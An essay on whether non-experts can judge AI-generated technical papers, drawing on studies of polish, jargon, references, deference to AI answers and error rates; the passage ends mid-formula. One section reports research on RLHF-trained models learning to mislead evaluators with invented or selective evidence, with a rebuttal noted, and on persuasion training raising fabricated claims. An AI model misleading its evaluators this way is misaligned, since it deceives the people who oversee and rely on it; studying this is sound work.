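# Can Non-Experts Judge AI-Generated Technical Writing?

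## What it takes to judge a technical paper, and what an outsider lacks

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a complete technical paper, with theorems, tables and references, in minutes. Judging such a paper means deciding whether to believe it. A specialist, someone who does research in the paper's field, can work through the steps its conclusion depends on. A non-expert, or outsider, has no working knowledge of the field but may be an expert in another.

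Outsiders can't ignore AI papers, because many are right. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), by the mathematician Terence Tao, describes a controlled trial called First Proof, in which four AI systems attempted ten research-level problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the problems and none to the other three. An outsider given one of these solutions would have needed some way to tell whether it deserved to pass.

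In *Reflections on Vibe Researching* (2026), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, describes being in that position. In January 2026 he gave ChatGPT 5.2 Pro a one-line prompt, which TaxProf Blog's *Using ChatGPT to Write Whole Law Review Articles?* reprints: "Write me a paper that will get published in Econometrica." Econometrica is one of the most selective journals in economics. After 19 minutes and 10 seconds, Gans had an entire paper but "no idea what it is saying", and he could not rule out that it was complete nonsense. ChatGPT's assessment was that the paper needed more work before publication, so he asked Gemini, Google's model, whether it made sense. Gemini's answer was that the paper was "scientifically coherent" and had found a genuine gap in a top-tier paper (a statistical method called OT-GMM was slow to compute) and filled it with the correct mathematical tool.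 It added that "if implemented" the paper would probably be publishable.

Gans left it to others to work out who was right. No econometrician seems to have published an assessment of the paper since.

### Five questions that are easy to run together

A reader who asks whether a paper is good may want to know whether it is correct, meaning that its claims are true and its arguments or data support them. Or the reader may want to know whether it is coherent, meaning that its parts fit together, with terms used consistently and conclusions that follow from what came before. The reader may also be asking whether the result is new and worth knowing, whether the paper reports what was really done, or whether an AI wrote it. Gemini's verdict on Gans's paper covered coherence and novelty, but not whether any particular derivation was correct.

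People treat these questions as one because doing so caused few problems for a long time. Tao makes a similar point about the goals of mathematics. Solving problems, developing techniques and deepening understanding used to advance together, so progress on one was a usable proxy for progress on the others. He expects AI to advance some of these goals without the others, and examples are already easy to find.

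In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, typed an open problem into GPT-5.4 Pro. The problem was a conjecture by Paul Erdős about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Erdős had defined a score for such sets and guessed that the maximum score falls to exactly one as the numbers in the set grow. Price did not know the problem's history. He told Scientific American, in *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, that the model "came up with what looked like a right solution". The solution was correct, and its method was new for problems of this kind. Yet the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman, who had tried to prove the conjecture, called the raw text "quite poor" and said that an expert had to sift through it to work out what it meant. A reader who judged the proof by the quality of its writing would have rejected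 a correct and original result.

The opposite error is at least as easy to make. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) compares three write-ups of economic theory produced with AI help. The cleanest, which was ready to send to a referee, had been verified the least, while a rougher one had flags on its unproved claims and a list of what remained to be shown. Three documents are too few to establish a correlation, as the paper acknowledges, but they show that a document can look finished when its argument hasn't been checked.

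Judging whether a paper is correct means judging both its conclusion and its argument, since a true conclusion can rest on a faulty argument. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had released on central problems in mathematics. The authors' own checking tool, which the paper promotes, found the mistakes, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions survived revision, so the mistakes are acceptable to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but not to someone who wants to reuse the argument elsewhere.

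A correct result may also be already known. AI tools have helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved on the website that tracks them, but another article in Scientific American describes most of that help as "souped-up literature search" that found solutions already published. A correct result may also be new but of little interest. Gans found this with several papers from his year of AI-first research, and he recognised their modest importance only when referees pointed it out.

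Whether a paper reports what was really done is a separate question, and it arises mostly where there are data. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines papers by nine AI research agents, systems that run experiments and write them up. The unsupported numbers in those papers were mostly real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. For example, a program might reach 91% accuracy on one test, and the paper might give 91% as its result on another. The claim is then false, even though the figure is real and the paragraph around it may be coherent.

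Knowing whether an AI wrote a paper answers none of the other questions about it, though authorship gets a lot of attention. Most people cannot detect AI writing anyway. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews earlier evidence. Across six experiments with 4,600 participants, readers of self-presentations picked out the AI-written ones 50 to 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. People who use language models for writing every day do much better. Academic experience seems to help less. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. Software can do better still. *Science or Slop?* (2026) pairs 390 AI-generated papers with human papers on the same research problems, and its best single measure distinguishes them with an accuracy of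 0.905.

Even a perfect detector would not show whether a paper is sound. It would label Price's proof as AI-written, and the proof is correct. A 2021 paper by Enrico Moretti in the American Economic Review, which found that inventors in larger clusters patent more, would be labeled human. *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers* discusses a replication by Michael Wiebe, who found that Moretti's paper used the wrong model and contained a coding error. The result disappeared when he fixed both. A reader who knows whether a human or an AI wrote a paper can start from a base rate, the share of papers of that kind and origin that are sound, but can't tell from authorship whether a particular paper is one of them.

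### Direct and indirect judgement

A reader can judge a technical claim directly, by examining the argument or evidence, or indirectly, by examining who or what produced or endorsed it and inferring how likely it is to be true. Gans could not judge his econometrics paper directly, so he tried a version of indirect judgement by asking Gemini.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that everyone relies on indirect judgement, including researchers. Suppose person A has evidence for a proposition and person B has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it, even if B could not carry out the inquiry, assess A's evidence or even understand it. Hardwig held that B's belief in the proposition can then be rational. The alternative is to count most beliefs in any complex society as irrational, and to conclude that people become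 less rational as their society learns more.

Hardwig's main example comes from physics. In 1983 a collaboration of 99 authors submitted a short paper on the production of charmed particles. About 50 physicists had spent some 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then divided up the analysis, measured 300,000 interesting events and isolated the 47 that counted. Hardwig reports that many of the authors would not have known how a given number in their own article was reached. All of them were experimentalists who could not make the theoretical revisions the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. He adds that most footnotes citing earlier work are also appeals to authority. Specialists are therefore laypeople for much of their working day, and they differ from outsiders in how many of the key steps they can check themselves.

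Hardwig added the condition that the chain of trust must end with someone who possesses the evidence. If B trusts C because C trusts A, then A must actually have done the work. The charm experiment met this condition, however the work was divided. It is hard to name anyone at the end of the chain for Gans's paper, because Gans had not checked the argument and had no evidence that either program had. Tao describes a similar situation on sites that collect mathematical problems, such as the Erdős problems website, which already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs. For a substantial number of these, no human expert has yet volunteered to check the proof and vouch for the result, and in several cases the people who submitted the proofs have said they are not qualified to do this. Hardwig had human experts in mind, but his formula would work equally well for a program if B had good reasons to think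 the program had carried out the necessary inquiry. A large part of the problem is whether an outsider can have such reasons.

Even mathematicians cannot always check a proof. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) contains mathematicians' comments on an AI disproof of another Erdős conjecture. One contributor declines to assess the proof in detail because they lack a background in algebraic number theory.

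### Esoteric and exoteric statements

Hardwig also thought that laypeople could expose only the more obvious quacks by asking questions, because confirming a suspicion about a doctor generally takes a doctor's knowledge. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), was somewhat more hopeful. He argued that a layperson who lacks the expert's reasons for a claim may still have reasons to trust or doubt the expert, and he listed five kinds of evidence that could provide them. He also noted that an expert's argument can include exoteric statements, which anyone can assess, along with esoteric ones, which belong to the field and which an outsider cannot judge true or false from personal knowledge.

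A statement that only experts can assess may later become one that anyone can check. Goldman's example is a prediction that a solar eclipse will be visible in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. In 2001 only an astronomer could assess it, but on the day itself anyone in Santa Fe can check it by looking at the sky. Goldman also separates statements that outsiders cannot understand, usually because of the vocabulary, from statements they understand but cannot assess. This second distinction matters more now because a chatbot will explain any technical term on request. That removes the first obstacle but not the second, and readers may take their understanding of a statement as a reason to believe it.

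An outsider can check one part of Gemini's verdict on the Econometrica paper, the claim that a "top-tier paper" on OT-GMM exists. A search turns up a very probable candidate. *Optimally-Transported Generalized Method of Moments* (Schennach and Starck, 2025) introduced the method, and the journal version appeared under the same title in Econometrica in March 2026.

An outsider would find it harder to judge whether the method's slowness is a "genuine gap." The ordinary generalized method of moments estimates an unknown quantity by requiring certain averages in the data to equal zero. When there are more such requirements than unknowns, real data often cannot meet them all. Schennach and Starck let every data point shift a little, and look for the smallest shifts, measured by their average squared length, that make all the requirements hold. This calculation has to be repeated for each candidate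 value of the unknown, with as many points to move as there are observations. That sounds slow to an outsider, but the same paper gives a short algorithm that starts with the observed points, solves a simplified linear version of the problem, moves the points accordingly, and repeats until they stop moving. It also names a more reliable method for cases where the simple one fails. Someone who has run such estimators on real data could probably say whether the remaining speed problem is serious enough to deserve its own paper.

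The claim about the "correct mathematical tool" raises the same difficulty. Sinkhorn's algorithm, in its standard form, finds an efficient way to turn one known distribution into another. Here only the starting distribution is known, and the method has to find the target. The paper may adapt the algorithm successfully, but a reader must know both the algorithm and the estimator to tell. Gemini's remaining claim, that the work would probably be publishable, resembles the eclipse example. It is esoteric now but would become exoteric if someone carried out the work, sent it to a journal and received a decision. Even then, the outsider would learn what the referees thought but not why.

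Specialists easily forget that outsiders can't see much of what they see. In *I asked ChatGPT to look at a proof, here's what happened*, the set theorist Asaf Karagila mentions recent papers that were clearly written by a chatbot and contained obvious mistakes, then asks, "obvious to whom?" As an experiment, he had asked ChatGPT to find the mistake in a proof he had written with two colleagues. The proof had already been accepted for publication, and he knew of no mistake in it. ChatGPT produced a supposed mistake anyway. At one point the output included the claim that a certain kind of measure on a very large infinite number was not enough to place that number above a given level in the Mitchell order, a ranking that set theorists use. That claim is false almost by definition, and Karagila saw this immediately. A reader from outside set theory would have seen a confident objection in fluent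 technical prose and had no means of dismissing it.

### When checking is easier than producing

Outsiders might still hope to judge technical writing, because checking an answer can take far less skill than finding it. Finding the two primes that multiply to 8,633 takes some effort, but anyone given the answer, 89 and 97, can confirm it with a pencil. If the primes have a thousand digits each, a computer can still check the answer in a split second, as Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, but finding it is practically impossible. A completed sudoku is also easy to check, by going through the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes and comparing the grid with the printed clues.

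In both cases the check is complete, and an outsider can verify every step. It makes no difference who produced the answer or how. If all technical papers could be checked this way, there would be little need for indirect judgement.

Many tasks are not like this. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei ranks tasks by how hard they are to check compared with doing them. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Although Wei adds that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a good set of tests, can make checking easier, a new research result has no answer key.

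A long argument in a paper is harder to check than a sudoku, even though each step either follows or does not, because authors leave steps out. They write that something follows by a standard argument, and the reader has to know that argument and whether its conditions hold in this case. A reader who wants to accept the paper also has to be satisfied about every key step, whereas a critic has to find only one bad one, since that is enough to remove the support for the conclusion.

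Specialists manage this partly because they know which step defeated earlier attempts, and they read that step first. Scientific American quotes Tao as saying that everyone who had worked on Price's problem began with the same standard sequence of moves. The model instead used a formula well known in related areas. Someone who knew the usual approach could see where the new idea came in, but Price lacked that knowledge.

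Tao observes that difficult passages in a human proof tend to leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Readers can often use these to see where to slow down, even though the author didn't intend them as help. AI-written mathematics frequently dwells on trivial points and hurries past the novel ones, so an outsider who reads it all with equal care may give most of their attention to parts that were never in doubt. Another AI can't be relied on to find the weak point either. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) describes experiments by the economist Alexis Akira Toda in which no model located the true error in any of four flawed theory papers without substantial human guidance.

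A paper may not contain everything that determines whether its result is valid. Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, discusses statistical methods whose assumptions nobody can verify from the output alone. Schennach and Starck's estimator is a fair example. It assumes that errors in the recorded data cause the conflict among the requirements, but the cause might instead be a biased sample, and the software would return an estimate either way. Ashton argues that AI-assisted work of this kind does not reliably show when it has gone wrong, and that recognising any signs of error takes the same expertise the user was relying on the AI to replace.

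## Why polish, jargon and references mislead readers outside the field

A reader who can't follow a paper's argument can still see its surface signs, such as fluent prose, numbered equations, journal layout and a long list of references. Judging the paper by these signs is indirect. Fluent prose and a full bibliography suggest a careful author who knows the field, and such an author is more likely to be right. This inference holds only as long as careless or ignorant authors have trouble producing the same signs.

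### How much a sign should change a reader's mind

Probability theory makes this exact. Take the odds that a paper is sound, meaning the probability that it is sound divided by the probability that it isn't. When a reader notices a sign, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × P(sign | sound) / P(sign | unsound)

P(sign | sound) is the share of sound papers that have the sign, and P(sign | unsound) is the share of unsound papers that have it. Statisticians call the first divided by the second the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is one, the sign should not change the reader's belief about whether the paper is sound, even if nearly every sound paper has it. Someone who trusts a paper because good papers are well written, and this one is well written, has not considered how many unsound papers are well written too.

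Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all papers are sound, and that 80% of sound human-written papers have polished prose but only 20% of unsound ones do. The likelihood ratio is four, so a reader who sees polish should raise their estimate that the paper is sound from 50% to 80%. Now suppose that AI systems polish nearly everything, so that 98% of sound papers and 95% of unsound ones are polished. The ratio drops to about 1.03, and a reader who sees polish should raise their estimate only from 50% to about 51%.

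| Invented figures | Polished if sound | Polished if unsound | Likelihood ratio | Belief after seeing polish | Belief after seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| AI papers | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 51% | 29% |

In this example, clumsy prose would still count against an AI paper, but fewer than one AI paper in twenty would have it.

Checking more signs doesn't help much. In human writing, three signs that are each four times as common in sound papers as in unsound ones would raise a reader's confidence that a paper is sound from 50% to above 98%, if the signs varied independently among sound papers and among unsound ones. They rarely do, since an author who is careful about prose tends to be careful about references too. In AI writing, three signs that are each only 1.03 times as common in sound papers raise the reader's confidence from 50% to about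 52%.

Human authors also lose out if readers can't tell which papers AI wrote. Suppose AI wrote half of the sound papers and half of the unsound ones. Polish then appears in 89% of sound papers and 57.5% of unsound ones, so seeing it raises a reader's confidence that a paper is sound to only 61%, even if a human author spent weeks on the prose.

### Complex writing before and after language models

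Likelihood ratios for polish are hard to measure because someone would first have to establish which papers are sound. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used success in peer review as a substitute for soundness and examined whether complex writing predicts it.

They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before a journal has accepted them) from January 2018 to June 2024. These came from arXiv, which is strongest in physics, mathematics and computer science, bioRxiv (biology), and SSRN (social science and law). To identify AI-assisted preprints, the team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared how often each word occurred in the two versions. They used those frequencies to estimate the share of sentences in a later abstract that an AI had modified, and classed a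 preprint as AI-assisted if the estimate was above 10%.

The study measured complexity with a standard readability formula based on words per sentence and syllables per word. It measured quality by whether a preprint had been published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. This part of the study covers about 178,000 preprints on arXiv, 59,000 on bioRxiv and 32,000 on SSRN, all from 2023 onwards.

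In all three repositories, papers without detectable AI help were more likely to reach publication if their abstracts were more complex. Among AI-assisted papers, more complex abstracts went with a lower chance of publication. The team found the same pattern in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Words that advertise a paper's importance also went with success in papers without detectable AI help and with failure in AI-assisted ones.

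The effects are small, however. Based on the coefficients in Kusumegi and colleagues' supplement, a ten-point increase in complexity on arXiv is associated with about 4% higher odds of publication for papers written without AI help and about 9% lower odds for AI-assisted papers. After the team adjusted for field and month of posting, the differences shrank to roughly 2% higher and 2% lower. At ICLR, the same increase is associated with a change of 0.05 or less on a 1-to-10 score. Complex writing was only a weak sign of quality even before language models, so readers didn't lose a reliable test when the relationship reversed.

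Publication means that editors and referees accepted a paper, not that it is correct. The detector covered only abstracts and would miss AI text that authors had heavily rewritten. The reason for the reversal is unclear. The AI may have done more of the work in the more complex abstracts, or referees may have recognised the style and marked it down. The data end before reasoning models arrived, and the team expects later models to have much larger effects.

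Whatever the cause, elaborate vocabulary has become common. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, analysed 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and found that in 2024 the words became sharply more complex while the sentence structure became simpler. The shift appears across disciplines and journals of different standing, and is stronger among scholars who work where English is not the native language.

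This last finding is a reason not to count AI polish against a paper. Many sound researchers use a language model to put their results into good English. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that, depending on the repository, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43 to 89% more preprints after adopting one, compared with 24 to 46% more for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Readers who judged papers by their prose used to undervalue some of these researchers, and would do so again if they marked down prose that sounds like a chatbot.

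### Equations that mean nothing

Readers may also be swayed by a feature of a text that is no evidence of its quality. Kimmo Eriksson, who moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career, suspected that his new colleagues were too impressed by formulas. He tested this in *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) with 200 American adults who had postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. Each read two real abstracts, one about food sharing among Torres Strait islanders and one about former prisoners' job prospects, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

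Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. It presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

The sentence with the equation raised ratings by 4.7 points on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the effect differed greatly between fields. Readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the abstract with the equation 1.3 points lower, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Readers from the humanities and social sciences rated it 6.6 points higher, and those from other fields, such as education, 13.9 points higher. Experience in reading research did not reduce the effect. Readers who had read over 100 reports were at least as impressed by the equation as those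 who had read 10 to 100.

Readers who understand the equation have a reason to think worse of the abstract, but the others counted it in the abstract's favour. Mathematical training probably explains the difference, but Eriksson recorded only the field of each person's degree and did not test this. The participants were also paid 50 cents for a five-minute task, and might have been harder to impress if their answers had had consequences.

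### Why jargon satisfies

In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), Francisco Cruz and Tania Lombrozo report nine experiments with 6,698 participants. In one, people read explanations of why certain candy gives off light when crushed. The plain version was circular: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." Another version added that "charged leptons collide", which explains nothing further to someone who doesn't know what a lepton is.

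Jargon of this kind raised the average satisfaction rating by 0.68 points, from 2.81. It did not raise satisfaction with complete explanations, which set out each step from the crushing to the light, and it lowered satisfaction when it replaced plain words in them. Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and then assume that the technical term fills it. Readers also reported fewer gaps when jargon was included. The effect persisted when the researchers made terms up, for instance by turning "hydrolysis" into "dryholysis", so readers can't have been drawing on real knowledge of the words.

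Jargon made the writer seem like an expert whether the explanation was circular or complete, but it made only the circular explanations more satisfying. The writer's apparent expertise therefore can't account for the increase in satisfaction.

Laypeople can tell a full explanation from an empty one to some extent. Jargon raised the ratings of circular explanations, but they still scored well below complete explanations without jargon, which scored 4.40. Writing their own explanation of the phenomenon also helped. People's satisfaction with the circular version containing jargon then fell by 0.42 points, while their satisfaction with the plain circular version rose slightly.

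An outsider could use this exercise by closing the paper and trying to explain how its conclusion follows. This would expose a missing step but is less likely to expose a false one, and an AI-written proof may well include every step with an error in one of them. The experiments did not test whether the exercise exposes false steps, because they only compared empty explanations with full ones.

### When the text is easy

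Plain writing may also mislead readers by making them too confident in their own judgement. In a study that Alex Fradera describes for the British Psychological Society, Lisa Scharrer of the University of Münster and her colleagues gave 73 Germans of varied educational backgrounds science articles, some written for a lay audience and others for experts. According to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, people who had read the lay articles trusted their own judgement more and felt less need to consult someone more knowledgeable. The researchers suggest that a simplified text gives readers the impression that they already understand most of the subject.

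Later work makes this finding less secure. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* reports a survey of 1,192 people who read a text with more or less jargon. The survey did not reproduce the harm from avoiding jargon, and readers of the plainer text rated the author's integrity and goodwill higher. In *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues gave 1,467 lay readers short summaries that varied in how easy they were to read and how scientific their style was. A scientific style increased trust more than ease did. Scharrer's experiment was small, and the evidence that jargon impresses people is stronger than the evidence that simplicity makes them overconfident.

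Users can ask a chatbot for a simple summary of a technical paper it has written. Understanding the summary is worthwhile, but a proof in the paper can fail at a step that the summary leaves out.

### How people treat an answer from an AI

The readers discussed so far had only a text in front of them. In the experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), participants could consult an AI while solving puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

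Shaw and Nave gave seven such puzzles to 359 people in a laboratory. A third worked alone, and the rest could ask an assistant built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short, confident explanation. People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

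These two figures also form a likelihood ratio, of about 1.16, so acceptance by a reader of this kind is very weak evidence that an answer is correct. If the assistant is right half the time, learning that such a reader accepted its answer should raise one's belief in that answer from 50% to about 54%.

People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The average of the two is about 51%, so an assistant that was wrong half the time did not lower the overall score. Confidence rose more than accuracy, from an average of 65.3% among people working alone to 77.0% among those with the assistant, and it was not noticeably lower among people who had received more wrong answers.

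Two more experiments brought the total to 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts, including a small online repeat of the first experiment. A 30-second limit lowered scores but did not change the pattern. Participants who earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they were right, rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers. By the same calculation as before, their acceptance of an answer would raise belief that it was right from 50% to about 61%. Readers of technical papers seldom get this kind of feedback.

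Outsiders are often better off admitting that they can't tell than accepting or rejecting what they read. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people admitted this less often after receiving AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they earned money for accuracy. The AI was almost always wrong on the questions used, and whether the effect is as strong with a mostly reliable AI remains untested.

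### From short tasks to long papers

These people read abstracts, explanations of a sentence or more, and puzzles, but none of them judged a long technical paper. Shaw told PsyPost (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*) that his experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI.

A technical paper is harder for an outsider to check than the bat-and-ball puzzle. Anyone who doubts that the ball costs ten cents can add up the prices and see that the total is wrong. The participants in Shaw and Nave's study could check their answers but often didn't. An outsider reading an econometrics paper may be unable to check it even if they want to, so the habit of checking, which incentives can improve, would help less.

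In other respects the experiments may exaggerate the problem. Someone who intends to rely on a paper can take a week over it and ask a colleague. The assistant's error rate was also artificial. A person who always follows an AI that is right nine times out of ten on some type of question will also be right nine times out of ten, which may be far better than they could do alone. Shaw and Nave similarly write that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. The experiments do establish that people fail to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. They would fail in the same way with a better AI, though it would do less harm. I can only guess how much of this carries over to a 40-page paper, and I know of no measurement that would settle it.

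### Training that rewards approval

The likelihood ratio may depend partly on how developers train the models. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model until its answers score well. An error that raters overlook doesn't lower the score, and a wrong answer argued persuasively scores as well as a correct one. Such training could therefore make convincing signs more common among wrong answers.

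Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. After the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their output, although the share that was correct barely changed. In one version of the question task, evaluators accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training. The researchers found invented or selective evidence and subtle flaws in the model's arguments.

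Researchers cited this result widely as a warning, but it may not be valid. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code, which they think made the training unrealistic and much easier for the models to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no support for the original claims. The percentages are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training. The critics still accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead, both in theory and in deployed systems.

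*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a more recent experiment that rewarded models only for how far they shifted a receiver's belief. In one set of test games against stubborn receivers, the average number of fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. This shows that fabrication can grow quickly when nothing in the training penalises it. The figures can't be applied to a chatbot's technical papers, though, because developers of commercial models don't use persuasion as the sole reward.

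### An absurd paper that looks legitimate

People can also use a model to fake the signs of a sound paper. In April 2026, Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a completely absurd research paper that would look legitimate at first glance. The model refused a few times before it complied. *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (Turner, 2026) describes the result, which used the template of a leading machine-learning conference. It had professional-looking charts, a theorem with a sketch of a proof, comparisons with eight existing methods, an ethics statement and 35 references to real papers.

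Its central claim was that a neural network can work out how proteins fold from data on gene activity in single cells. Those data record how much messenger RNA a cell contains, which roughly indicates how much of a protein the cell is making, but they contain no information about the shapes the protein passes through as it folds. A biologist would object to the premise straight away, but an outsider would see that both topics concern cells and proteins and have no reason to doubt that gene activity could reveal folding.

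Readers need different knowledge to notice other faults. The paper combined three kinds of data through a technique that requires a shared representation, and assumed they had one. The proof omitted every important step. Turner thinks a reader would need to know both machine learning and single-cell genomics to notice that the references were unrelated to the claims they accompanied. A specialist in only one field is partly an outsider and could easily assume that the unfamiliar half was correct.

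Some of the faults were what Goldman calls exoteric, meaning that anyone could have found them. The link to the code did not work, and the authors' institutions did not exist. The acknowledgements thanked anonymous reviewers, though nobody had reviewed the paper. It also cited "concurrent studies" from 2017, 2019 and 2022. An outsider who spent half an hour clicking and searching would have had good reason to be suspicious without understanding any biology.

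Turner's test shows that such a paper is easy to make, but not how many people it would fool, because he did not give it to human readers. The paper may also have been easier to expose than a flawed one written in good faith. A researcher who uses AI in earnest will usually have a real institution and code that runs, so only a specialist can see the remaining faults.

### What a reference can and can't show

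References look like the easiest part of a paper to check. Language models can invent them, with plausible authors, titles and journals, but an outsider can often catch this by searching for the title. An invented reference is strong evidence that nobody checked the paper properly, while finding none is much weaker evidence in the paper's favour.

Finding an invented reference should change a reader's confidence in a paper much more than finding none. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones contain an invented reference. A reader who initially gives a paper a 50% chance of being sound should lower that to about 5% after finding one. If the reader checks the whole list and every reference exists, the chance should rise only to about 55%, since 80% of unsound papers would also pass. As more authors use software to confirm that their references exist, passing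 will be even weaker evidence that a paper is sound.

The study in Science by Kusumegi and colleagues does not show how common invented references are, because the team counted only citations it could confirm as real. De Vaan explains this in the American Institute of Chemical Engineers article *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), and his team is studying the invented ones separately. Among the real citations, researchers who adopted language models cited more books, along with newer and slightly less famous work. Kusumegi and colleagues take this as a sign that AI helps people discover a wider literature. That may be so, but a citation count can't show whether the author read the book, and a model can now assemble in seconds the kind of varied bibliography that used to suggest wide reading.

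A real paper may not support the claim it is cited for. It may be on the right topic but report something else. It may support the claim only for certain patients, materials or types of equation, a restriction the new paper doesn't mention. It may repeat the claim from an earlier source without testing it. Or it may be wrong, as Moretti's article on inventors in large clusters was.

Turner's fake paper claimed that it had identified 847 targets for new drugs and that other studies had independently confirmed 23 of them. The three works it cited for this are real, but none was meant to identify drug targets. One is an atlas of how cells package their DNA, one is a white paper for a project to map human cells, and one proposes a coordinate system for such maps.

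An outsider could discover this by reading three abstracts. If the cited papers did concern drug targets, checking whether their experiments confirmed these particular ones would be harder, because the reader would have to know what counts as confirmation in that field. Tools that link each claim to a passage in its source can save search time, but someone still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim.

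## How length makes errors harder to find

An outsider with a free afternoon could question every claim in a two-page paper and look up every reference. A forty-page paper has perhaps twenty times as many claims, so in the same time the outsider could check only a small fraction of them.

### Many claims, few key steps

Suppose a paper makes N claims and each is right with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are right is

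P(no errors) = q^N

If a hypothetical paper makes 200 claims and each has a 99% chance of being right, the paper has only a 13% chance of having no errors, because 0.99^200 is about 0.13. With 20 claims, the chance would be 82%.

Most readers can tolerate some errors, though, because only an error in a key step removes the support for the conclusion. If 20 of the 200 claims are key steps, the chance that all 20 are right is again 82%, regardless of any errors in the other 180.

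Many published papers contain mistakes, but far fewer seem to contain serious ones. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on GPT-5 over 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, and an average of 4.66 per paper. But only 24 to 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had a mistake it flagged as potentially substantive, meaning one that could change a result or mislead a typical reader. The researchers examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263. The checker missed 40% of the mistakes they had planted in other papers as a test, so the published papers probably contain more mistakes than it flagged.

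Smaller-scale evidence from medicine is similar. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* classifies 38 errors that journals had corrected in clinical trial reports, and counts six as major, meaning they affected the study's conclusions. The count excludes errors that nobody noticed. In mathematics, *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* relies on anecdotes, but they suggest that flawed proofs of true claims are much more common than false claims.

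The formula also assumes that one error doesn't make another more likely. This is rarely true of a technical paper. Later steps reuse earlier ones, and an author who misunderstands a method will misapply it each time, so errors cluster in some papers. In the earlier example, an average of two errors per paper left 13% of papers free of error. If the same number of errors were concentrated in one paper out of five, with ten in each, 80% would be free of error.

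Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, apply both objections to a well-known argument that long AI outputs are doomed. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If every token had the same independent chance of being wrong, the chance of a fully correct text would shrink exponentially with length. They propose this instead:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

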